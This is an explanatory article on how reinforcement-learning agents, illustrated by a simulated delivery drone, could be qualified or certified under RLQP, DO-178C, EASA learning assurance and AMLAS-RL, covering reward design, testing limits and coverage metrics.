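# Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process: certifying reinforcement-learning agents before deployment

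## Reinforcement-learning agents and what it means to qualify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called an agent, receives a numerical score for its actions, and training adjusts the program to raise that score. Engineers use this method for control tasks whose rules are hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) gives drone racing and fine manipulation with a robot hand as examples.

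Qualification is the documented decision that an agent meets its requirements for a stated use. For ordinary software, that decision relies heavily on a written design that reviewers can read. A trained agent has no such design, because its behaviour is encoded in the weights of a neural network. The Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP), a seven-step framework from Michigan Technological University, the research company ARiA and the US Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center, is one attempt to qualify agents without a readable design.

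AI agents already fly full-size aircraft. In July 2026 an agent controlled a modified F-16 over Florida while a test pilot sat in the cockpit, ready to take over with a switch (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target jet over eight flights of the X-62, an experimental aircraft. Neither Lockheed Martin's release nor Taylor's account of the F-16 flights, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (2026), gives the training method, so the flights are evidence about AI agents in general but perhaps not about reinforcement learning. Unlike the F-16, a delivery drone has no pilot aboard to take over, so permission to fly it has to rest on evidence about the agent or about equipment that can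 overrule the agent.

### The loop and what training maximises

Take the drone that Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, analyse in simulation. It is a quadrotor that takes off from a pad, crosses open air, finds its way through a forest and delivers a package. The researchers modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor, and gave it a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), GPS and a sensor for acceleration and rotation. Three limits apply:

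- The drone flies no faster than 15 m/s.
- It stays at least 0.25 m away from every obstacle.
- It delivers the package within 0.5 m of the target.

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the sensor readings at that moment. Its policy, the function that maps observations to actions, produces a command for the drone's controls. The drone moves, the sensors produce a new observation, and the reward function returns a number for the step. The loop then repeats. One complete run, from take-off to delivery or crash, is an episode. Between batches of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

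Nearly all of this happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the drone, its sensors and the forest, because using a real drone would be expensive. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their agent for 20 million time steps, and an untrained agent crashes often.

Training looks for the policy π* that earns the most reward on average:

π* = arg max E[ Σ γ^t r_t | π ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

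Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value, an average over everything that varies between episodes, such as starting position or wind. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Senczyszyn and colleagues set it to 0.99, so at take-off a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value, and a crash 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. The same crash counts for much more in the steps just before it, which is where the agent mostly learns to avoid it. An engineer chooses γ, and that choice affects how much a distant accident matters to the result.

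The formula includes none of the drone's three limits. They affect training only if an engineer turns them into rewards and penalties, and even then other rewards can outweigh the penalties. If the penalty for flying close to a tree is small enough, a policy that passes 0.20 m from one and arrives sooner can outscore a policy that keeps its distance. A high score therefore doesn't show that a policy meets the limits, which is what qualification has to decide.

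### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum (Van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), distinguishes offline learning, which takes place during development, from online learning, which takes place after deployment. An agent can also do both. A frozen policy comes from offline learning alone. The developer stops training, fixes the weights and submits that version.

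Almost every proposal for approving agents assumes a frozen policy, because evidence applies only to the particular set of weights that was tested. If the weights change in service, earlier test results no longer describe the policy in use. But a drone that kept learning could adapt to a worn propeller or a denser forest instead of relying on a policy fitted to the simulator.

Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that conventional verification methods all rely on the program staying fixed. A frozen policy that always takes its highest-rated action gives the same action for the same observation, so engineers can write a requirement such as "from these states, never take that action" and check it once. If the agent keeps learning in service, each update may invalidate that check, which leaves monitoring during operation as the main recourse.

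Online learning also creates a hazard, because an agent has to try actions that it does not currently rate best in order to find better behaviour. Many algorithms do this by sometimes acting at random, which is harmless in a simulator but could cause a collision half a metre from a tree. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that restricting exploration makes the system safer but can severely limit what it learns.

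The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction. Its 2024 roadmap calls for separate assurance methods for "learned (static) AI" and "learning (dynamic) AI". Assurance of learned AI can be part of ordinary system design and validation, according to a passage quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. The agency is more concerned about learning systems, which may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken "their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

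The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) to models that are frozen at the time of approval, and it excluded all reinforcement learning, even frozen models. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which addresses reinforcement learning.

A frozen policy gives the same action for the same observation, but the flight is still unpredictable because gusts and sensor noise determine which observations the policy receives. A developer can also retrain the agent later and submit the new version, which raises the question of how much of the old evidence still applies.

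### Verification, validation, qualification and certification

These four words overlap in everyday use, so readers often think developers mean one when they mean another. Applied to the drone, the words differ as follows.

| Term | Question | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Does the agent meet the written requirement, for example 0.25 m from every obstacle? | The developer's engineers; a customer may repeat the work |
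| Validation | Is 0.25 m the right requirement for a forest in which branches sway? | The developer, with the customer and the people who will operate the drone |
| Qualification | Is the evidence good enough to use this agent for this delivery task? | The developer or the customer |
| Certification | Does the product meet the rules that apply to it? | A legal authority, on evidence from an applicant |

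A drone can pass verification and fail validation. If it keeps exactly 0.25 m from where each branch hangs in still air, but the branches move by 0.4 m in a breeze, the agent meets the requirement but the required distance is too small. The term "validation" can be confusing because machine-learning engineers also use it for checking a model on held-out data during development, which doesn't involve judging whether the requirement suits the use.

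Qualification is the least uniformly used of the four terms. Hilburn (2021), in *Army Software Suitability Statement Criteria for AI*, describes the Armaments Center's practice for software, in which quality engineers collect the evidence for a release decision and record it in a formal statement. The customer can also run the process from the start. Under the *General Qualification Process* of NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, a manufacturer applies for qualification testing, and the command then requests a survey of the manufacturing plant. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Qualification Process and Impact to System Assurance*, apply the word to data sets as well as models, so it does not always refer to a finished product.

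In RLQP, "evaluation and validation" of the trained agent comes one step before "comparison and qualification". In one version of their diagram, Senczyszyn and colleagues label the later step "approval", which fits the idea of qualification as a decision somebody makes after testing.

None of this amounts to certification. An army's decision to qualify a drone for its own use is not a civil authority's finding that the drone complies with civil rules. Even after certification, the people who built the product remain responsible for it. The FAA, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, holds the system designer and the AI developer responsible for whether a system meets its requirements, "not the AI itself".

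Aviation engineers also speak of "tool qualification", which is different from qualifying an agent. A tool here is software that helps build or check other software, such as a code generator or a program that measures test coverage. Qualifying it means showing that engineers may rely on its output without checking it another way. The drone's policy isn't a tool, because it flies the aircraft. The simulator is closer to one, because it produces much of the evidence about the policy.

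### What makes the drone hard to qualify

A conventional autopilot divides the job into parts such as perception, path planning and motor control, and engineers can verify each part against its own objective. The learned policy maps observations directly to actions. Its three limits constrain the outcome but leave nearly everything else open, including which side of a tree to pass, how sharply to turn, what to do when two trunks are equally close, and whether to descend in the middle of a turn. Training settles these choices without an engineer deciding any of them. People often choose the method for this reason, since the agent may find a better route than a designer would have. It also means a reviewer can't check those choices against a designer's intention.

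Adding more requirements is unlikely to rule out every unwanted behaviour, because learning algorithms are known for finding solutions that people would not consider. Requirements can also be hard to state precisely. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider the requirement that the agent should not behave erratically, which most people would accept. It is too vague to check formally, and a more precise version may no longer cover some of the behaviour that the vague one was meant to exclude.

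Differences between the simulator and the world are a separate problem. The drone has experienced only simulated air, sensors and trees, and real ones will differ in ways that the simulator's programmers did not foresee or lacked the resources to model. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a faithful simulation and that real flights may reveal losses that no simulation captures. Even within the simulator, their agent failed more often in stronger wind.

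Small differences matter more for an agent than for a program that labels photographs, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. If a gust pushes the drone 10 cm towards a trunk, into a position that was uncommon in training, and the policy corrects a little too weakly, the drone ends up in an even rarer position, where the next correction is worse. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long run, because the errors compound. A test that feeds the policy one observation at a time and checks each answer would miss this.

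Some failures are too rare to show up in testing, and the training objective does little to remove them. In an invented example, a delivery earns 100 points and a crash loses 1,000. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 flights then averages 99.89 points, against 100 for a policy that never crashes. If the crashing policy gains 0.2 points per flight by flying closer to the trees, its average rises to 100.09, and training will favour it.

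Testing is unlikely to reveal the difference. A policy that crashes on average once in 10,000 flights has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 independent test flights without a crash. A fleet using that policy for 10,000 deliveries a day would lose an average of one drone a day.

More test flights help, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that no finite set of tests can certify that a neural network behaves correctly across a complete and possibly very large space of inputs. For the drone, that space includes every arrangement of trees, every wind and every sensor error, in every order in which they might occur. Testers can improve their odds of finding failures by targeting conditions that seem likely to cause them, such as strong wind near dense clusters of trees, instead of sampling ordinary flights. But somebody has to guess which conditions those are, and Senczyszyn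 and colleagues concede that even systematic testing of this sort may miss rare cases.

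## What software certification demands and where a learned policy does not fit

Tests cannot cover every input to ordinary software either. A hand-written autopilot reads dozens of sensor values many times a second, in too many combinations to test. Certification authorities therefore also want evidence of how the developer specified, wrote and checked the program. The main standard for that evidence in airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, finished in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules.

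### How DO-178C works

Engineers first assess the whole aircraft and work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect sets a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
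| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew in serious difficulty | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller margin, or an inconvenience such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The same program can have different levels on different aircraft. If an authority applied the standard to the delivery drone, which carries no people, the level would depend largely on who might be on the ground below.

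Much of the work concerns requirements. Engineers break down each high-level requirement, such as the drone's minimum distance of 0.25 m from obstacles, into low-level requirements precise enough to program from. One might limit the drone to 2 m/s whenever the nearest obstacle is less than 1 m away. Programmers write code for each low-level requirement, and testers write tests for it. The developer records the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions, which is called traceability. A reviewer can trace the 0.25 m requirement to its code and test results, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If no requirement justifies the line, the developer has to explain it or remove it.

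Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercised. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, meaning every decision in the code comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that, under MC/DC, tests must exercise every factor that contributes to a choice and show that each can change the outcome by itself.

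Suppose the drone brakes if an obstacle is near and, in addition, either the drone is closing on it or the rangefinder reports a fault. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Obstacle near | Closing | Rangefinder fault | Drone brakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether an obstacle is near, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the drone is closing, and tests 3 and 4 only in the fault. Decision coverage needs just tests 1 and 2, which would both pass even if the programmer had forgotten about the rangefinder. Test 4 would catch the omission. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) point out in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that when code remains unexercised after all the tests, the tests or requirements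 may be incomplete, or the code may do something nobody intended.

The developer also has to keep every requirement, source file and test under configuration control. This means identifying each version, controlling changes and archiving the results, so that the developer can prove the program on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification and is strictest for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator.

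IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, ranks hazards by severity and probability and bases the required rigour of software work partly on how much control the software has.

### Which demands carry over

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at the time. Training derives a program's rules from data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. In their view, this makes most earlier standards inapplicable.

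That seems too sweeping for DO-178C, because some of its demands have little to do with where the rules came from.

| Demand | What happens to it for a neural policy |
| --- | --- |
| Correct code, tested on the aircraft's own computer | Applies unchanged to the code that executes the network |
| Planning, quality assurance, configuration control | Apply unchanged, with more to archive |
| Requirements and traceability | Need reinterpretation |
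| Tool qualification | Applies to code generators; needs reinterpretation for the training program |
| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve, but loses its force |

A network on a drone is still a program. Its code reads the sensors, multiplies the readings by the weights and sends commands to the motors. It can run out of memory, respond too late or round numbers differently from the computer used to train it. Engineers can write ordinary requirements against all of these faults, for example that each command must arrive within 10 ms and match a reference calculation to three decimal places.

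Dmitriev and colleagues find that DO-178C applies without modification to the conventional software around a network, and that a developer can meet the planning, quality-assurance and configuration objectives at any level. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that the industry's draft standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, also reuses DO-178C for software, and DO-254, the equivalent standard for electronic hardware, once the trained model goes onto the aircraft. The hardware may be harder to certify than the code, because networks often run on graphics processors, and Dmitriev and colleagues describe their many-core designs as a separate certification challenge.

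For an agent, the archive has to include the weights, the reward function, the simulator version and the random seeds, since changing any of these could produce a different policy.

Tool qualification is harder to apply to a learned policy. It suits a converter that turns a trained network into code, because engineers can state exactly what the converter should produce. The training program's output, the weights, also ends up on the aircraft. But qualifying that program would only show that it runs the learning algorithm correctly, and a correct algorithm can still produce a policy that passes 0.20 m from a tree.

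### Requirements with no place in the code

The drone's high-level requirements still apply to a learned policy, because a tester can measure the distance to a tree regardless of what produced the flight path. The low-level requirements disappear, because no engineer wrote a rule such as slowing to 2 m/s at 1 m from an obstacle. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) point out in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* that the network's weights determine the action in combination, not individually. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for a trained network.

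In DO-178C, a "parameter data item" is a file, such as a configuration table, that changes how a program behaves without changing its code. A network's weights fit that description, but the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small sets of parameters and impossible for a large network, so they do not use the category.

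A developer can still trace requirements to the things that people chose. For the 0.25 m limit, these would be the penalty for flying too close, the simulated forests in which the agent was trained with that penalty, and the tests that measured its distance from trees. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA similarly asks the applicant to trace the parameters of the machine-learning part's operating envelope, such as a range of weather conditions, to those of the whole system. The applicant also has to tell the safety assessment team about any requirements that arise during development and don't derive from a higher-level requirement. For example, the safety engineers would need to know if the drone's developer decided to ignore LiDAR readings beyond 10 m to speed up training.

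This kind of tracing shows that someone thought about the requirement at every stage. In ordinary software, a trace also leads to the lines of code that implement the requirement, which a reviewer can read. For a learned policy, the trace ends at the training setup and the test results, so only the tests provide evidence of whether the policy keeps its distance.

### Why full coverage says little about a network

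A hypothetical policy network for the drone, with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 4 outputs, has 5,764 weights and biases. The code that executes it is short because the same few lines run for all 128 hidden neurons. For each neuron, a loop multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds up the results. In the hidden layers, another line then replaces any negative total with zero.

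Running this code on a single observation executes every statement. Each loop condition is true while the loop continues and false when it ends. The check for a negative total comes out both ways if at least one hidden neuron has a negative total and another has a positive one, which is almost certain with 128 neurons. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. A single observation, such as one of the drone hovering over its pad in still air, can therefore achieve full coverage at level A.

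Most of the network's behaviour remains untested. Different observations set different neurons to zero, and each pattern of zeros makes the network compute a different formula. The 128 neurons allow 2^128 patterns, or about 3 × 10^38. Most of these cannot occur with only 20 inputs, but a great many can, and the observation over the pad tested only one. A coverage report would not reveal this gap, because the network has no separate branches to list as untested, whereas a hand-written controller might have one for two equally close trunks.

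Dmitriev and colleagues quote the same result from the paper on DeepXplore, a neural network testing tool, that one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. They conclude that a developer can meet the coverage objectives, but that this is generally uninformative and finding unintended functions takes additional work.

Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of statements. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that coverage should follow neuron activity because each layer depends on the activity of the one before it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several such measures. Top-K neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if some test makes it one of the K most active in its layer. A version of MC/DC for networks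 requires tests to show that each neuron in one layer independently affects each neuron in the next.

Higher scores on these measures do not necessarily mean better tests. In a small experiment, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for an image classifier. Some of the inputs were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network. Test sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs tended to score lower on an MC/DC-style measure (correlation −0.54), and five simpler coverage measures showed no clear positive correlation with that share. The experiment used only one classifier and one method of attack, so it is not conclusive for flight policies. But the measures would probably do no better there, because they score one input at a time and a policy's errors can build up over a whole flight.

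### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA has responded by moving much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. It calls this learning assurance, which means planned, systematic work to justify confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also perform well on data not used in training (generalisation) and work in all foreseeable conditions (robustness).

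Engineers usually draw software development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm climbs back up through tests, each of which checks the work at the same height on the left. Machine learning needs two such descents, because the model that the developer trains is not yet the program that flies. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces the resulting W shape to a project that the agency carried out with Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, in 2020. The process runs roughly as follows:

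1. The applicant writes requirements for the machine-learning part, including its operating envelope and the quality of the data.
2. The applicant collects and prepares the data, labels it if the learning is supervised, and divides it into training, validation and test sets.
3. The developer plans the training and carries it out, using the training and validation sets.
4. The developer verifies the trained model on the test set, which completes the first V.
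5. Engineers convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
6. They verify the converted model on the test set, integrate it with the rest of the system, check the data and learning steps independently, and confirm that the requirements hold.

Ordinary development assurance continues alongside for every part of the system that involves no learning.

Step 2 provides much of the assurance that structural coverage no longer can. The applicant must show that the data is complete and representative of the operating envelope. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing the envelope into cells and counting the data points in each. If the drone's envelope had five parameters, such as wind speed and tree density, and the applicant split each into ten ranges, there would be 100,000 cells. An empty cell would point to untried conditions, much as an unexecuted branch does in ordinary code.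 But the count covers only the parameters someone thought to include, and EASA admits that reliable information about how conditions are distributed is hard to obtain. In most cases it expects experts to use their judgement.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the MLEAP research project, says the project sought concrete ways to comply in three areas, namely representative data, generalisation and robustness. In Issue 02, EASA is cautious about how widely the methods apply, and at first it would accept no supervised-learning component that contains a level A or B item.

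ED-324/ARP6983 follows the same W shape. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), released that month, still listed the standard as under development.

### An agent that generates its own data

The supervised-learning objectives in Issue 02 assume that someone has collected a data set, labeled each item with the right answer and set part of it aside for testing. An agent has no fixed data set because it generates data continuously by interacting with its environment, as Tambon and colleagues note. This makes EASA's objectives on labels, representative data and separate test sets hard to apply.

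Unlike a label on a photograph, which gives the correct answer, a reward rates only the action the agent took and does not show whether another would have been better. Checking the drone's 20 million training steps for wrongly calculated rewards would find programming errors but would not reveal that the reward function itself favours flying too close to trees.

Representativeness is hard to achieve because the policy influences which data the agent collects. As the drone's agent improves, it flies close to trunks less often, so it gathers less experience of near-collisions, where its choices matter most. Its early training flights include many near-collisions, but they came from policies that the training algorithm has since replaced. The developer can correct the imbalance by starting some episodes in dangerous positions, but someone has to decide which positions to use and how often.

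A developer also cannot set aside a tenth of the recorded observations as a test set, because observations from an old policy's flights do not show where the new policy would fly. The developer could instead keep some forests and wind patterns out of training and fly the frozen policy through them, which would test whether it copes with new forests. But if the same simulator produces the training and test flights, a mistake in how it models gusts affects both, and the tests cannot expose it. The forests would then meet EASA's requirement for independent test data, but the simulated physics would not.

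The objectives still serve a purpose, since a reviewer needs to know what the agent experienced and whether the tests were new to it, but the material under review has to change. EASA describes learning assurance as concerned with "data or scenarios". Ribeiro and colleagues propose requiring that the simulated environment react as the real one does and that the simulated agent resemble the one in service. They also want the agent to take only allowed actions. EUROCAE plans a report for June 2027 on where ED-324/ARP6983 falls short for reinforcement learning.

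### A route through the existing standard at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer can already certify some networks under DO-178C as it stands. They make four main assumptions:

- The network's weights stay frozen in operation.
- The learning is supervised.
- Training takes place before the software process begins, and the software team receives the finished network as its low-level requirements.
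- The network performs a level D function, whose failure would have only a minor effect.

Treating a network as a set of requirements follows the established practice of model-based development, in which engineers build a model of the intended behaviour and write code from it. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers this practice. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can write code from it too.

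Under the third assumption, the difficulties with traceability and verification lie in the low-level requirements, for which DO-178C has no objectives at level D. It doesn't require structural coverage at that level either. The remaining work is mostly to write high-level requirements in ordinary language and test the software against them with both normal and abnormal inputs. Testers can run these tests on a network as they would on any other program.

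The argument looks sound, but it depends on how little level D requires. It provides no further information about what the network does between the tested inputs. Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues leave the higher levels for future work.

It is less clear whether a frozen policy could take the same route. Ribeiro and colleagues say the assumptions apply only to supervised learning. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude systems that keep learning in operation, citing reinforcement learning as an example, but they do not discuss an agent whose weights the developer has frozen. The level D argument does not seem to depend on labels, so such a policy might qualify, with simulated episodes in place of test images. Even then, the route would suit a policy that suggests a more economical climb to a pilot who can ignore it, but not one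 that steers a drone over a crowded street.

### Whether process evidence ever measured safety

A developer might object that DO-178C holds networks to a standard of proof that ordinary software never met. The DO-178C objectives cover how people develop and check a program, not how often it causes harm. A program can meet all 71 level A objectives and still correctly implement a dangerous requirement, which is why authorities also require a safety assessment of the whole system. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO/PAS 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The developer could argue that if traces and coverage never established safety, a policy should not fail for lacking them, and its flight record would be a fairer test.

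A flight record cannot replace process evidence for the worst failures, even though the objection is right about what process evidence measures. Authorities generally want a catastrophic failure on a large airliner to be no more likely than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying continuously would take some 114,000 years to log that many. Process evidence helps because it gives a reviewer grounds to draw conclusions about cases the tests did not cover. A reviewer who has read the drone's braking rule and seen each condition change the outcome can reasonably expect the rule to work at untested distances. With a network, the reviewer has the test results but no readable rule to connect them.

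The FAA has introduced the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C that prescribes fewer activities. According to Tambon and colleagues, an applicant must show three things: that the specified behaviour is the desired behaviour, that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions, and that anything in it beyond what the specification needs does no unacceptable harm. They thought in 2021 that the lack of a clear checklist made the approach harder to enforce, and they saw little sign of wide adoption. A learned policy would probably have most trouble with the third requirement, because an applicant cannot examine a network part by part and identify what the specification does not need.

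## The seven-step process and two alternatives

DO-178C and EASA's learning assurance help a civil authority approve other organisations' aircraft. The US Army approves its own equipment, and RLQP came from its search for a way to approve equipment that uses machine learning.

The Army calls this approval materiel release. *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) describes a review board that must find a system safe, suitable and supportable before soldiers receive it. A system is suitable if it meets its requirements reliably enough for its missions, and supportable if the Army can maintain it and train people to use it. The board reads documents such as a safety certification, a test command's evaluation and a statement of software quality. Werner's colleagues at the Armaments Center listed more than 100 pieces of work that they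 thought the Army needed in order to reduce the risk of releasing systems that contain AI.

### The research contract

One item on that list was a contract under the Small Business Technology Transfer programme, which pays small companies to do research with universities. The Army wanted ways to verify machine-learning models and data for safety-critical armaments. It chose two teams for a six-month first phase, ARiA with Arizona State University and the software company OptTek with the University of Alabama in Huntsville (Schumeg and Werner, 2023, *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*). ARiA's team proposed a Machine Learning Qualification Process. According to Werner and colleagues, it combined measures of quality with data cards and model cards, which are standard summaries of a data set or model.

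In May 2024 the Armaments Center awarded ARiA a second-phase contract worth up to $1,149,247 over two years, according to HigherGov's contract data page *W15QKN24C0038* (2024). ARiA was the only bidder. Senczyszyn and colleagues credited this contract in a talk on RLQP on 17 September 2025. Their paper for the Reliability and Maintainability Symposium followed in March 2026.

RLQP looks like a revision of a diagram that Schumeg and Werner showed in October 2023, which arranged seven boxes in a V and covered machine learning in general. Two boxes changed the most, both in ways that suit an agent that generates its own data. "Algorithm and data sourcing" became "algorithm implementation and simulation environment", and "data curation" became "reward and cost functions and safety requirements".

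### The seven steps

The first three steps run down the left arm of the V, training is at the bottom, and the last three run up the right arm. Senczyszyn and colleagues name the steps in their slides but don't define each step's inputs or outputs. Schumeg and Werner's notes on the older diagram and the team's study of the delivery drone give a fair idea of what each step involves.

The process starts with requirements (step 1). The customer describes the mission, and engineers turn the description into testable statements, such as "the drone must stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle". Schumeg and Werner also want requirements for features that make later testing possible, such as "test hooks", which let testers read or change signals inside the system. A common mistake is to leave out how often the agent may break a requirement. The drone might never be allowed within 0.25 m of an obstacle,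 or it might be allowed there on at most one flight in a thousand, and testers would need very different evidence for each.

In step 2, the team works from the requirements to choose and program a learning algorithm and build the simulator. For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. They ran 50 trials to tune its settings before the main training run. The step fails if the simulator lacks something important. For example, a real drone gets extra lift from its rotors near the ground. An agent trained without this effect might land perfectly in simulation but bounce on a real pad.

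In step 3, the team turns the requirements into scores for training. Besides the reward function, it can write a cost function, which counts violations separately so that the algorithm keeps them below a limit instead of accepting more of them to gain speed. The step also produces safety requirements, which seems late because the simulator already exists. If the team decides then that the drone must cope with a blocked sensor, it may have to go back and simulate blocked sensors. The step can also fail because a penalty is too weak. The drone's first agent came within 0.25 m of a tree even in still air, and Senczyszyn and colleagues then changed the reward function to penalise this.

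Training (step 4) takes the algorithm, the simulator and the reward function, and produces an agent. Sometimes training fails visibly, with the reward no longer rising while the drone still crashes. A worse failure is when the reward looks good but the agent has faced only easy conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded only from later tests that their drone had experienced too few disturbances in training.

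Those tests belong to step 5, evaluation and validation. The team flies the trained agent under perturbations and records how often it fails and how. The slides list four kinds of perturbation: partly hidden surroundings, noise in the sensors or actions, changes in the environment, and delayed inputs. Testing each kind separately can miss failures that occur only when two kinds are combined. But five strengths of each kind give 625 combinations, and flying each combination 20 times would take 12,500 flights, which is practical only in a simulator. The slides give no method for validation, which means checking that the requirements suit the mission.

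In step 6, comparison and qualification, the team compares the results for all the candidate agents and approves one or none. Ranking the candidates is the easier part. It shows which agent fails least often, but even that agent may fail too often for the mission. When the team picks the best of several agents on the same tests, the winner's score also tends to overstate its performance.

In step 7, engineers install the approved agent in the real system and people start to use it. This produces a working product and a growing record of its behavior. Integration can invalidate earlier evidence. For example, if the drone's onboard computer delivers each command 50 ms later than in the simulator, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels another 0.75 m before it reacts, three times the required separation. An Army system would also need materiel release before soldiers used it. Werner notes that soldiers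 may then use it only for its intended form, fit and function, and that any other use would require a new evaluation.

### The two loops

Senczyszyn and colleagues add two loops to the V. One, labelled "repeat for all algorithms", presumably covers steps 2 to 5, since the comparison in step 6 needs results from every candidate. The comparison is fair only if the candidates face the same tests and the team puts similar effort into each. A team that tunes its favourite algorithm over 50 trials and a rival over five will learn little about which is better.

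The other loop runs from use back to requirements. Suppose operators start sending the drone to houses with washing lines, which are too thin for its rangefinder to detect reliably. The team would write a requirement about thin obstacles, add such obstacles to the simulator and work through the remaining steps again. The 2023 diagram has a similar loop, in which use also generates new data. For an agent, this data could include flight records that show where the simulator is wrong.

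The most likely outcome is that an agent fails step 5 and needs more training, but neither label covers this case. The team handles it through RL-STPA, its hazard analysis method, which feeds failures back into the reward function and the training programme.

### The drone-landing result

In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the framework on a drone that lands by itself. They report that, without appropriate training, failure rates rose "by up to 60%" when several perturbations acted together.

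The abstract does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the agent failed 5% of landings in calm conditions, a 60% relative increase would raise the failure rate to 8%, while an increase of 60 percentage points would raise it to 65%. An agent that fails 8% of landings might need only a little more training, but one that fails 65% would be useless in bad weather.

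The team's obstacle-avoidance tests give some indication of what the landing figure means. In those tests, failures rose by 60 percentage points, from 0% in still air to 60% in an 18 m/s wind. But the tests involved a different task and only one kind of perturbation, so they aren't conclusive.

On either reading, the result supports testing disturbances together. It is weaker evidence of whether RLQP works as a qualification process. Testing that would require comparing RLQP's decisions to approve or reject agents with how those agents later performed.

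### AMLAS-RL and the assurance case

RLQP organises the work of building and testing an agent, while AMLAS-RL also organises the argument that the agent is safe. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS-RL from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an earlier method for supervised learning.

The product of either method is an assurance case. Its writer starts with a broad claim, for example that a delivery vehicle is acceptably safe in a given warehouse, and breaks it down until each smaller claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Imrie and colleagues use a simulated wheeled vehicle as their example. One branch of its case might look like this:

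- Claim: the vehicle collides on no more than 10% of missions.
- Evidence: it collided in 27 of 500 simulated trials, or 5.4%.
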